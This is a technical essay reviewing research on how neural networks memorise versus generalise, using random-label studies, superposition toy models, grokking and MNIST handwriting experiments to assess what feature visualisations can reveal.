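Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. With the same settings, a convolutional network fitted the training set perfectly on both real and random labels. It classified 85.75% of the test photographs correctly after training on real labels, but only 9.78% after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

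So a network can reach perfect training accuracy with features that are useless for new images. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ different images of $d$ pixels. Their construction has $n$ hidden units that all share the same $d$ weights, chosen so that every training image gets a different weighted sum. The units differ only in their thresholds and output weights.

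For example, suppose three images have weighted sums of 1, 2 and 3, and the network should output 1, 0 and 1. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 with output weights of 2, −6 and 10 give exactly these outputs. For the third image, the output is $2(2.5) - 6(1.5) + 10(0.5) = 1$.

Activation maximisation would give the same picture for every hidden unit in this network, and that picture would not reveal any training image. The thresholds and output weights store all the memorised labels. Gradient descent is unlikely to find this solution, but its existence proves that a network can memorise its training data without the pictures showing it. For all of MNIST, the construction needs 120,784 parameters, about twice as many as the small digit reader has.

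### Shared patterns come first

Networks can fit both real and random labels, but in different ways. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected network for one epoch from 100 random initialisations and recorded its errors on 1,000 images. With real data, in almost every run it classified many of the same images correctly and others incorrectly. When noise replaced the images, all the examples were about equally hard.

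In another experiment, researchers gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. They concluded that networks learn shared patterns first and memorise later. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a likely reason: early in training, the gradients from wrongly labelled images point in inconsistent directions and tend to cancel, while those from images with a common pattern add up.

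We should therefore expect a visualisation series to show common strokes early and details of particular images later. But a late detail isn't necessarily memorised, since rare writing styles also appear late, as in the two-pixel example above.

### How much random labels change the pictures

The first step of softmax regression shows why early pictures are hard to interpret. The picture for digit $k$ starts as $\mu_k - \mu$, the average of the images with that label minus the average of all images. With shuffled labels, $\mu_k$ is the average of about 6,000 unrelated digits. If a pixel's grey level has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference at that pixel is typically about 0.004. With real labels, the difference was −0.3 in the gap at the top of the 4.

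Fixing the picture's norm, as recommended earlier, would stretch these tiny differences to full contrast. Neighbouring pixels in handwriting tend to be light or dark together, so random averages differ in smooth blotches rather than speckle. A viewer might well mistake the blotches for parts of strokes.

Something similar happens in deeper networks. Arpit and colleagues show the first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on randomly labelled photographs, and take them as a sign that the network still used patterns shared between images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) explain this structure in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They prove that, for Gaussian inputs, training on random labels aligns the covariance of the first-layer weights with the covariance of the data. The weights therefore vary along the same directions as the data.

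Approximately the same alignment appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels. It was not obvious in individual filters and became visible only when the filters of 70 networks were combined. So a researcher who compared a few first-layer pictures could easily miss what the networks had learned, and wouldn't find a reliable sign of memorisation.

Features learned from random labels can help a network learn real ones. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs and then on 25,000 others with real labels. In some settings it learned the real labels faster than a network trained from scratch, even after they had scaled its weights back to their initial size. In others it learned more slowly, because units in the later layers had specialised so much that many stayed at zero on the new images.

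Later layers are a better place to look for memorisation than earlier ones, and counting the units that never activate on held-out digits is a simple check that needs no visualisations. Comparing several random seeds may also help. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks had learned from the same data and concluded that they have "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". If that holds for digits, features that recur across seeds are more likely to be general than features that appear in only one run.

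There is moderate evidence that pictures from networks that memorise differ from pictures from networks that generalise. The overfit photograph classifier described earlier gave worse pictures than a well-trained one, but these experiments provide no way to tell confidently from a single network's pictures that it had memorised its data.

### A toy model that stores its training examples

The clearest visual difference comes from a model small enough to plot completely. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained it on artificial inputs with 10,000 features. Each feature is zero with a probability of 99.9%, so an input has about ten active features, and they scale every input to length 1. The network has to squeeze an input $x$ into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

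$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 independent values, so the network can store only some of the information. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Because $h$ has only two entries, Henighan and colleagues could plot both the features and the training examples in two dimensions. The feature plot has an arrow for each column of $W$, and the training example plot has an arrow for each example's $h$.

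With few training examples, the arrows for the features form a messy scatter, but those for the $T$ examples point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network has stored the examples themselves. To see how this can work, suppose there are at least four examples and no two of them share an active feature. Multiplying $h_i$ by $W^\top$ gives a mixture of all the training examples, in which example $j$ has the weight $h_j \cdot h_i$. If the corners are at distance $\ell$ from the centre, the correct example gets a weight of $\ell^2$ and its two neighbours get $\ell^2 \cos(2\pi/T)$. The biases can subtract the neighbours' share, and ReLU then removes everything except the correct example. It comes back at full strength if

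$$\ell^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/T)}$$

This is 1 for four examples and about 46 for 30, so the arrows have to get longer as the corners get closer together. A new input that shares no features with the training examples would have $h = 0$, and the network couldn't reconstruct it.

With a large training set, five features instead point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. The examples also trace out the pentagon, but only because most examples with any of the five features have just one. This counts as a general solution because the network treats the five features the same way in any input. It still reconstructs inputs very poorly, since about 99.5% of them contain none of the five.

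To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues calculate how much of a dimension each training example has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. If four examples form a square with corners at distance 1, the sum for each is $1 + 0 + 1 + 0$, so each example has half a dimension. A polygon with $T$ corners gives $2/T$. The same formula applied to the columns of $W$ gives the dimensionality of each feature. Example dimensionality is high for small training sets, and a few features have high dimensionality for large ones. In between, the test loss gets worse before it improves, which is a case of double descent.

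The original plots were confusing for training sets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) attributes to poor optimisation. With better learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss for sets of up to about 500,000 examples. Above about 1,000 examples, however, the network gradually moved from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones. A digit reader that did the same might store a cluster of similar 4s, and the picture of that cluster could look just like a general feature.

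Two outside researchers, Jermyn and Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern, though Jermyn's models needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with about 5,000 for the original models. His models learned these features once each had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. When he repeated one example five times among 30,000, the network memorised it alongside four general features. A network can therefore memorise and generalise at the same time, and memorising rare examples can improve its accuracy.

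Henighan and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds for real networks, and these follow-ups also use toy models. The same comparison can be made in a digit reader by plotting a late layer's activations for training digits and for held-out digits. If the training digits are much further apart than the held-out ones, the layer has probably stored something specific to them. Activation maximisation alone wouldn't show this, because in the memorising toy network the order is visible only when one plots the examples.

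### Delayed generalisation

Testing whether feature visualisations change before test accuracy does is easier when a network fits its training set long before it generalises. This happens in grokking, where training accuracy becomes nearly perfect while test accuracy stays low, and test accuracy rises only after much more training. Researchers first described grokking on small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number.

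In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a network on addition and plotted its embeddings, the list of values it learns for each number, at several stages of training. They also used a simpler model, which adds two embeddings before decoding the result, to explain why structure in the plot helps. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, a model that has learned $6 + 8 = 14$ also gets $5 + 9$ right without having seen it. The share of possible matches of this kind that actually occurred predicted accuracy well.

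These plots show that pictures can reveal generalisation, but not that they reveal it early, since Liu and colleagues say that the structure in the plots coincides with generalisation. Interpreting the plots also depends on knowing that numbers belong in a line or a circle, and handwriting has no such known layout.

Networks trained on MNIST don't normally grok. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) made a three-layer network do so by training it on only 1,000 digits and multiplying its initial weights by a constant greater than 1. The network quickly fitted the training digits, and its test accuracy improved much later.

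Their explanation concerns the norm of the weights. Many settings of large weights fit the training digits, but those that also generalise have a norm near some smaller value $w_c$. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, slowly brings the norm down from its initial value $w_0$. If decay at rate $\gamma$ is the only force acting, the norm is $w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$ and reaches $w_c$ at

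$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

With $w_0 = 4w_c$, this takes 1.4 units of time at a decay rate of 1 and 14 units at a rate of 0.1. On MNIST, the delay grew roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$ for rates between 0.1 and 1. At lower rates, the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts.

*A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) reproduces grokking on MNIST and attributes it to the frequencies the network learns first. Frequency here means how quickly the output varies as the input moves along the main direction of the data. Networks usually learn slow variation first, but large initial weights disturb this order. The comparison run without grokking had ordinary initial weights but also a different optimiser, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

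Both MNIST studies use numerical measures, so we can only predict what the pictures would show. If weight decay shrinks every weight by the same factor, it doesn't by itself change a picture with a fixed norm. But gradient descent keeps restoring the weights needed to fit the training digits and not the random speckle, so the first-layer pictures should gradually clear. This might start during the plateau.

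Such a warning is unlikely in an ordinary digit-recognition network. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that training and test loss behave similarly when the network is trained on all 60,000 digit images, and they argue that raw pixels are already close to a good representation.

### Whether anything inside changes first

The best evidence for hidden progress comes from modular addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric formula that a grokked network uses for this task, then measured how much of the formula was present at each checkpoint. The formula developed gradually during the plateau, well before test accuracy rose, and the network removed its memorising components last.

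Such measures split the network's output into a part that follows the known rule and a remainder. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the same split to a checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid. If the rule-following part alone keeps improving on test data, the network is making progress that doesn't show in its full output. We can't split the output this way for handwriting, because nobody has an exact formula for what makes a 4.

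More general measures have been less useful for predicting when a network will move from memorising to generalising. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the norm of the weights typically shifts at or after this transition, and that measures based on the spectrum of the weights give little advance notice. It proposes measuring how cleanly the classes separate inside the network instead.

The size of a reported lead also depends on the thresholds. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), which studies two tasks on symbol sequences, dates the internal signal to the point where it exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. It dates grokking to when test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations. Suppose accuracy starts to climb at step 4,000 and reaches 98% at step 10,000, while the signal passes its threshold at step 4,500. The signal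 then leads by 5,500 steps under these definitions, even though accuracy began to climb before the signal passed its threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends recording accuracy at several thresholds and keeping the full record of training.

Another line of work measures how much a network's hidden features change during training, regardless of their quality. In lazy training, the hidden features barely change, and the network mostly learns new ways to combine them. In feature-learning training, also called rich training, the hidden features change a lot. Large initial weights favour lazy training, since adding 0.5 to a weight of 10, for example, changes it by only 5%. A lazy network can still become more accurate, so the visualisations of its hidden units could stay almost the same while it learns to generalise.

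*Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) measures this from the last hidden layer, where a network with ten outputs needs only about ten directions. The score uses centred kernel alignment to compare the layer with an ideal one that contains only the directions the outputs use. It is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 if the layer contains many other directions. Calculating it doesn't require labels or accuracy.

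The score seems to be more reliable than older measures. In one MNIST run with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate, accuracy stayed at about 10%. The weight norm, the distance from the initial features and a measure of class separation all wrongly indicated strong feature learning. The new score rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating no feature learning.

Nam and colleagues also applied it to grokking in modular division, where it showed a change from lazy to feature-learning training. But they compared only step 200, before grokking, with step 3,000, after grokking, so their results can't show whether the features changed before accuracy did.

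On arithmetic tasks with a known rule, some internal measures change before test accuracy does. These experiments don't establish this for MNIST, and none of them shows that visualisations of units change before test accuracy.

### From internal changes to failures on new data

Even a reliable early signal of feature learning wouldn't predict how well a network generalises. Nam and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 photographs, with none, 10% or all of the labels shuffled. All three scored below 0.1, which indicates strong feature learning, but their test accuracy differed according to how useful the features were.

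A second experiment reversed the usual advantage of feature learning. The first ten pixels of each MNIST image encoded a label, which was correct in training and random in testing. A fully trained network learned to rely on this code and generalised poorly, while a network in which only the last layer could learn used the whole image and generalised better. On 1,000 ordinary MNIST digits, by contrast, networks that learned more features did better. Test accuracy was 92.7% at a score of 0.05 and 88.3% at 0.56, where a lower score means more feature learning.

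Pictures might have helped with the coded digits. The ten pixels have fixed positions, so they should stand out in the first-layer weights, and a viewer could predict that the network would fail when the code was wrong. That would be an advantage over the score, which measures how much the network has learned but not what. Nam and colleagues don't test this, since their visualisations are graphs of how many features the network uses and how strong they are.

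Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, follow the clouds of activations that different classes produce. Their measure, manifold capacity, is higher when the clouds are easier to separate, and it is approximately

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

where $R$ is a cloud's radius relative to the distance of its centre from zero, and $D$ is the number of directions in which it varies. With $D = 10$, halving the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5.

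Chou and colleagues found that changes in capacity matched how strongly they had pushed a network towards feature learning. They also used the geometry to study generalisation to images unlike the training set. However, they computed capacity from labelled test images, and anyone who has those can measure test accuracy directly. Capacity is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for warning of one early.

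Arpit and colleagues' critical sample ratio, which needs images but no labels, is the share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels can change the network's answer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with more random labels had higher ratios and lower validation accuracy. The ratio also rose sharply when a network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. This is the most direct evidence here that memorisation can be detected from the network itself, but it comes from training sets with deliberately wrong labels, and the ratio also rises during training on clean data.

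There is even less evidence for pictures. Punjabi and Katsaggelos saw mixed class features at epoch 20, but accuracy had already dropped by then. A fair test would be to train, say, 20 networks to read handwritten digits, with different amounts of label noise, and stop them all at the same training accuracy. People who see only the pictures would then rank the networks by how many errors they expect on digits from new writers. The pictures would be worth the effort only if this ranking were more accurate than one based on the critical sample ratio.

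## Unfamiliar handwriting: templates, stored variants and shared parts

To read a 4 by a new writer, a network has to match it with something it learned from other writers. That could be one blurred average of all 4s, a large collection of remembered styles, or a stock of strokes that recur in many digits. Feature visualisation should produce different pictures in each case. Some simple classifiers work in only one of these ways, and their results on MNIST show how much of a network's performance each could explain.

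### One blurred template per digit

In the template explanation, each output unit compares the image with a single picture of its digit, roughly the average of the training examples. The blur in that average allows for small differences between writers. Without this blur, a template with the values $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ for a row of five pixels through a vertical stroke gives an identical row a score of 1. If a new writer puts the stroke one pixel further right, the row becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$ and scores 0, the same as a blank row.

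Now suppose half of the training writers put the stroke in the middle, a quarter put it one pixel to the left and a quarter one pixel to the right. The average is $(0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0)$. With this blurred template, the centred stroke scores 0.5 and the shifted one scores 0.25, so the shift halves the score instead of reducing it to zero.

The blur also lets in the wrong shapes. The row $(0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$, which could come from the two sides of a narrow 0, scores 0.5 as well, exactly as much as a perfectly centred stroke. Training can choose better weights than the average, but for any linear unit

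$$a(\text{left}) + a(\text{right}) = a(\text{both}) + a(\text{neither})$$

where each term is the activation for an image with a stroke in that position. So no linear unit can accept a stroke on either side while rejecting both a pair of strokes and an empty row.

Even so, templates classify most MNIST digits correctly. *non neural*, a web page about simple digit classifiers, reports 82% accuracy from multiplying each test image by the ten class averages and picking the highest score. LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12.0% for a linear classifier with trained weights. Deskewing the digits reduces this to 8.4%, so the blur evidently doesn't accommodate slant very well. A quadratic classifier can multiply its inputs together, so the equation above doesn't apply to it. It has an error of 3.3% using only 40 principal components of the images.

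If the network recognised unfamiliar handwriting using templates alone, the pictures for its output units would start as blurred digits, as derived earlier for softmax regression, and later become speckled. At any checkpoint, every starting image would lead to the same picture for a given output unit, because a linear unit has only one peak when the norm is fixed. The pictures for hidden units would be mixtures of average digits.

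LeNet-5, a convolutional network, misclassifies 95 of the 10,000 test digits (0.95%), while the linear classifier misclassifies about 1,200. Templates therefore can't explain how LeNet-5 reads at least 1,100 of the digits that the linear classifier gets wrong. Deep networks arguably begin as nearly linear classifiers, so the template explanation may still be right early in training. It may also be right for most easy digits later on.

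### A collection of known styles

A network could instead cover the variety of handwriting with many templates and label a new digit by the closest one. The nearest-neighbour classifier does this, using the training images themselves as templates. With ordinary Euclidean distance, LeCun and colleagues list the 5.0% error given in the first section and 3.09% from another experimenter. The method does about as well beyond the public test set, since Yadav and Bottou found only a slightly higher nearest-neighbour error rate on their 50,000 reconstructed digits, within the margin of error.

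Storing examples is a good start, but much of the accuracy comes from deciding which differences to ignore when comparing digits. Deskewing, noise removal and blurring lowered the error from 3.09% to 1.80%. Using a slightly different distance measure and allowing shifts of up to two pixels gave an error of 1.22%, and a method that lets the stored digits bend reached 0.52%.

The collection doesn't need to contain every training image. In *Simple coarse graining and sampling strategies for image recognition*, Whitelam (2018) merged similar digits with the same label into averages, and started a new average whenever the existing ones misclassified a digit. This turned 5,000 digits into about 750 averages, with an error of about 5%. Ten such sets, or about 7,500 averages, had an error of 2.8%, the same as all 60,000 original images. Each average smooths out small differences within one style,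 as the single blurred template does for a whole class.

*K-Means Kernel Classifier* (2020) reports a similar trend for a trained classifier built on representative images. The classifier's error fell from 3.0% with 100 representatives per digit to 1.3% with 2,500.

But adding more examples has diminishing returns. Whitelam found that the error falls roughly as a power of the number of stored images. If every tenfold increase halved the error, reducing it from 2.8% to 0.35% would take 1,000 times as many images, or 60 million.

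In a network that works this way, the output unit for a digit should have many facets, each a complete digit in a recognisable style. Pictures of some hidden units should also show whole digits. Over training, common styles should appear before rare ones, as in the two-pixel example.

The most serious difficulty for this explanation is the network's limited size. The small digit reader from the first section has about 59,000 weights and biases, and a full-size template needs 784 numbers, so it could store only about 75 templates. Whitelam's set of 750 averages uses ten times as many numbers as the digit reader and still has a higher error, about 5% compared with 4%. The network can't reach this accuracy just by storing whole images.

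The network could store variants in a later layer, where each takes up only 64 numbers. The earlier layers would then have to turn the image into a compact description that works for many styles, which would itself contribute to generalisation.

### Why a single odd digit may be worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason for networks to store unusual examples. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different ways of writing a 7, and assumes that many of them are rare. A network may need at least one training example of a rare style to classify it reliably.

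Feldman measures how far a network has memorised the label of training example $i$ by

$$\mathrm{mem}_i = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If models from repeated training runs classify an odd 7 correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 30% of the time when it isn't, its memorisation score is 0.65.

Suppose a style appears only once among 60,000 training digits. It could be an atypical style that makes up one in 60,000 digits, or an outlier that makes up one in 6 million. An atypical style has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and an outlier has about a 1% chance. If there are 100 outlier styles for every atypical one, about 27% of the styles that appear once are atypical. The learner can't distinguish these from the outliers, so it can benefit from the atypical examples only by memorising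 the outliers too.

Feldman proves that when a style appears exactly once in the training data, failing to fit that example adds at least $\tau_1$ to the learner's expected error, compared with the best possible learner. Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of such a style. In this example it is about $0.28/60{,}000$, so failing to fit 1,000 such digits would add about 0.46 percentage points to the error, nearly half of LeNet-5's total. For a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 styles and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that each such failure adds at least $0.47/50{,}000$.

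He also cites a comparison on MNIST in which a model reached 98% accuracy when trained with a strict privacy guarantee and 99.2% with ordinary training. The guarantee limits how much any one training example can affect the network, so it also limits memorisation. It can interfere with learning in other ways, so reduced memorisation may not explain all of the 1.2-point difference.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise some training examples that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test examples, as the stored-variant explanation predicts. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that networks also memorise mislabelled examples and others that don't help with any test image. Feldman would reply that the learner can't identify such examples in advance. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization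 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), considers it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

Under Feldman's definition, the average memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, which limits how much memorisation there can be on MNIST. If a network has 100% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy, the average score is about 0.01. If no score is negative, at most 2% of the training digits, or 1,200, can score above 0.5.

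This doesn't rule out stored styles. If the network had a separate template for a style with 20 examples in the training set, the template would hardly depend on any one of them, so none of the 20 would count as memorised.

### Styles in wide and narrow networks

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, looked for separate styles inside two convolutional networks trained on MNIST. The networks had 20 and 2,048 neurons in their last hidden layers, and both had 99.0% test accuracy. They visualised the networks with an activation atlas, which records a layer's activations for the training images, arranges them on a flat map so that similar activations lie close together, and divides the map into a grid. It then averages the activations in each cell and synthesises an image that activates the layer in the direction of that average.

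Both maps had a cluster for each digit. In the wide network's map, some of these contained smaller clusters, including one for closed 4s with a triangle, one for 2s with a loop and one for 7s with a crossbar. The narrow network's map had none of these smaller clusters, and neither did an atlas made directly from the digits' pixels.

The extra structure in wide networks is weaker evidence for stored variants than it first appears. Gilboa and Gur-Ari conclude that the task doesn't require it, since the narrow network was just as accurate without it. A cluster of crossed 7s shows that the layer still contains information about style, but the output unit may not treat those 7s separately, because a linear output unit only needs all the 7s to be on the same side of a boundary.

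The earlier layers were the same size in both networks, so the narrow network could still handle styles separately there and merge them just before the output. The two networks could also have equal overall accuracy but differ on rare styles. If only 1% of the test digits are 7s with crossbars, misclassifying an extra 10% of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore report accuracy for each style.

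The atlas also shows why pictures of single neurons can mislead. These pictures looked more like digits in the narrow network than in the wide one, where they weren't interpretable. A researcher who looked only at single neurons might conclude that the wide network had learned nothing about styles, although directions across the whole layer showed the styles clearly.

### Borrowing pieces from different digits

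Storing whole digits is wasteful if writers combine the same parts in different ways. Suppose a digit has three parts and each part has five common forms. That gives $5^3 = 125$ possible styles, but five well-chosen examples can contain all 15 forms. A classifier that recombines parts could recognise all 125 styles from those five examples.

Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer (2022), in *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier*, tested how much recombination helps without using a neural network. For a new image $B$ and the set of training images $A_i$ of digit $i$, their distance is

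$$D(B, A_i)^2 = \sum_W \min_{A \in A_i} \sum_{k \in W} \big(B(k) - A(k)\big)^2$$

where $W$ runs over small square windows centred on every pixel, and $k$ runs over the pixels in a window. An ordinary nearest neighbour has to match the whole image. Here the minimum is inside the sum over windows, so each window can match a different training image. For example, the top of a new 2 might match one person's handwriting while its base matches another's.

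On a slightly rearranged split of MNIST, the number of errors in 10,000 test digits depended on the size of the windows:

| Window size | Errors |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels | 407 |
| 5 by 5 | 185 |
| 11 by 11 | 106 |
| 23 by 23 | 148 |
| Whole image | 266 |

Recombining pieces removed 60% of the errors without adding any training data. The best windows were about half as wide as a digit, large enough for a loop or a junction of two strokes. Very small windows did worse than whole images, probably because they show too little of how the strokes are arranged. Adding copies of the training images shifted by one pixel reduced the 106 errors to 62.

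This is evidence that new handwriting often consists of familiar pieces in new combinations. It is weaker evidence for shared parts in a network, because the windows stay in fixed positions and a window of a 9 can match only other 9s, even if some 4s have an identical stem.

### Hidden units that don't look like strokes

If a network recognises digits by their parts, visualisations of some hidden units should show strokes, corners or loops, and those units should respond to several different digits. These visualisations should stop changing earlier in training than those of the output units, which depend on how the parts fit together. An output unit might also have facets that differ in only one part, such as 7s that are identical except for the crossbar.

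The hidden units of real digit networks don't fit this description neatly. The blog post *Looking for the Number 4 Inside the Black Box*, by Determined Quokka, describes a search for stroke detectors in a fully connected network with about 98% validation accuracy. One neuron concentrated on a small area, but others combined areas far apart, and many of the weight images were very noisy. One neuron looked very much like a detector for 4s, but when the blogger traced the weights back from the output for 4, that output depended more on a different neuron.

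This is one informal experiment, and averaging the weights ignores how often each neuron is active. Still, the experiment shows why a picture that looks like a part isn't enough. The wide network in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's study provides more careful evidence of the same problem.

The best reply to this objection is that parts don't have to correspond to single units. As in the two-neuron layer described earlier, a loop and a crossbar could each have their own direction even if every unit responds to a mixture of both. Fully connected layers also have no built-in bias towards small, connected areas of the image.

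But this reply makes the explanation harder to test by looking at pictures. A better test would be to edit the digits, for example by replacing round loops with pointed ones, and measure whether some direction in the layer responds to both kinds of loop in 6s, 8s and 9s.

### How a network could learn which parts are equivalent

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) studies the random hierarchy model, an artificial task in which the parts are known exactly. Each class can be written as any of $m$ equivalent groups of high-level parts, each of these parts as any of $m$ equivalent groups of smaller parts, and so on for $L$ levels. The paper calls equivalent groups synonyms. The rules that define the groups are random but unambiguous.

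In one version, there are eight classes, three levels and eight synonyms for each class or part, and every group is a pair. An input is a string of eight symbols, and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. Deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. In this version that is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs, which grows far faster. Deep networks in the lazy regime also failed to learn efficiently.

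The networks could identify synonyms by how each form relates to the labels. Suppose round and pointed loops at the top of a digit are equally common, and that with either form 60% of the digits are 9s and 40% are 8s. In a simplified network with a separate input for each form, one step of gradient descent changes a hidden unit's response to a form by an amount that depends only on how often that form occurs with each label. The unit therefore comes to respond in the same way to both forms, and later layers can treat them as one part. The network then doesn't need a separate template for a 9 with a pointed loop and a curly tail.

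This works only with enough data. With ten examples of each form, the observed share of 9s will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, which could make the two loops look different. With 1,000 examples, the typical error is 1.5 points. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate when the real differences between parts become larger than this sampling noise. If there are $v$ possible parts at each level and $P$ training examples, the two are about equal when

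$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_c\, m v}{P}}$$

which gives $P = n_c m^L$, the same number as in the experiments.

A direct measure of invariance is the change in a layer's activations when synonyms in the input are swapped, divided by the change between two unrelated inputs. This ratio fell towards 0 at about the same amount of training data at which the test error fell. The networks learned all levels of the hierarchy together as the amount of data grew. These results compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show the order in which a single network learns the parts during training.

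Deep networks can fail to discover shared parts even when they exist. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that no single part gave any information about the class, deep networks in most cases did little better than guessing, even after training on over 90% of the possible inputs.

Handwritten digits easily meet this condition, because the class averages alone give 82% accuracy. The simple correlations that make a blurred template work could also help a network group equivalent strokes. But real strokes vary continuously, overlap and differ greatly in frequency, so the formula doesn't reliably estimate how many digits a network needs.

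### Storing a part once and reusing it

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that storage and shared parts can also work together. In its linear model, the target is the sum of the values of the features in an input. If a training example has a target of 12 and its common features are known to add up to 9, its one rare feature must be worth 3. After that single example, the model can use the rare feature in any new combination.

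One experiment tested a similar idea with networks that receive three images and predict the sum of their labels. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but ten came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of the ten had an arbitrary label from 0 to 9 and appeared only once in the training set. The test inputs combined two of these characters, which never happened in training.

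| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each image separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes all three images together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only the one that processed the images separately could use the characters in new combinations. With strong weight decay, that network no longer memorised the rare characters, and its test loss rose sharply. In this task, memorisation helped only when the architecture let the network reuse what it had memorised.

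The experiment has two limits as evidence about reading unfamiliar handwriting. Its test used the same character images as training, so it measured performance on new combinations but not on new ways of drawing a character. The successful network also received the parts as three separate images, whereas an ordinary digit reader has to find the parts of a 4 itself.

### Different explanations at different layers

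The three explanations don't exclude each other, because each can describe a different stage of the same network. The output unit always applies one linear template to the last hidden layer, even if the earlier layers detect strokes or styles. LeCun and colleagues report that LeNet-4, another convolutional network, had an error of 1.1% both with its ordinary last layer and with a nearest-neighbour classifier in its place.

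On raw pixels, by contrast, replacing the linear classifier with nearest neighbours cut the error from 12.0% to 5.0% or less. LeNet-4's earlier layers seem to bring different styles of the same digit close enough together that one template works as well as a collection of examples. Those layers must therefore explain most of how the network recognises new handwriting.

The mix can also change during training. A network that reads digits could begin with blurred averages, then learn parts that many digits share, and finally store a few digits that those parts don't explain. Henighan and colleagues' toy models show that a network can hold general features and memorised examples at once. But nobody has traced this full sequence in an MNIST network, and some parts may well form while the output pictures still look like averages.

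One way to test whether a network relies on stored styles or shared parts is to withhold a combination of parts during training. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar, and some add a small downward tick at the left end of the top stroke. A researcher could remove every 7 with both marks from the training set, keep those with only one, and measure the errors on 7s with both at each checkpoint. If the network relies on whole styles, it should make clearly more errors on 7s with both marks than on 7s with either mark alone, and returning a few of the removed examples to the training set should greatly reduce those errors. If it relies on parts, it should read 7s with both marks about as well as one would expect from its results on each mark alone.

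A single picture of a unit that adds up evidence from parts can show both marks, even though no training digit had both. A unit with stored styles should instead have separate facets, each showing one mark.

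## Unfamiliar handwriting: built-in tolerance, learned tolerance and ignored detail

Templates, stored styles and shared parts are all things a network may keep from its training digits. A network can also read a new writer's 4 by ignoring what makes it different from other people's 4s. Its design may let it tolerate small differences even before training, or training may gradually make it less sensitive to them. Or it may rely on so few cues that most differences between writers never affect its output.

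### Differences that the design absorbs

Convolutional networks have some tolerance built in. In the 1980s, Fukushima designed a forerunner, the neocognitron, so that moving a character would not affect the network's final response. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, write that its output stayed the same when characters moved, changed size or bent slightly, even if it had never trained on them.

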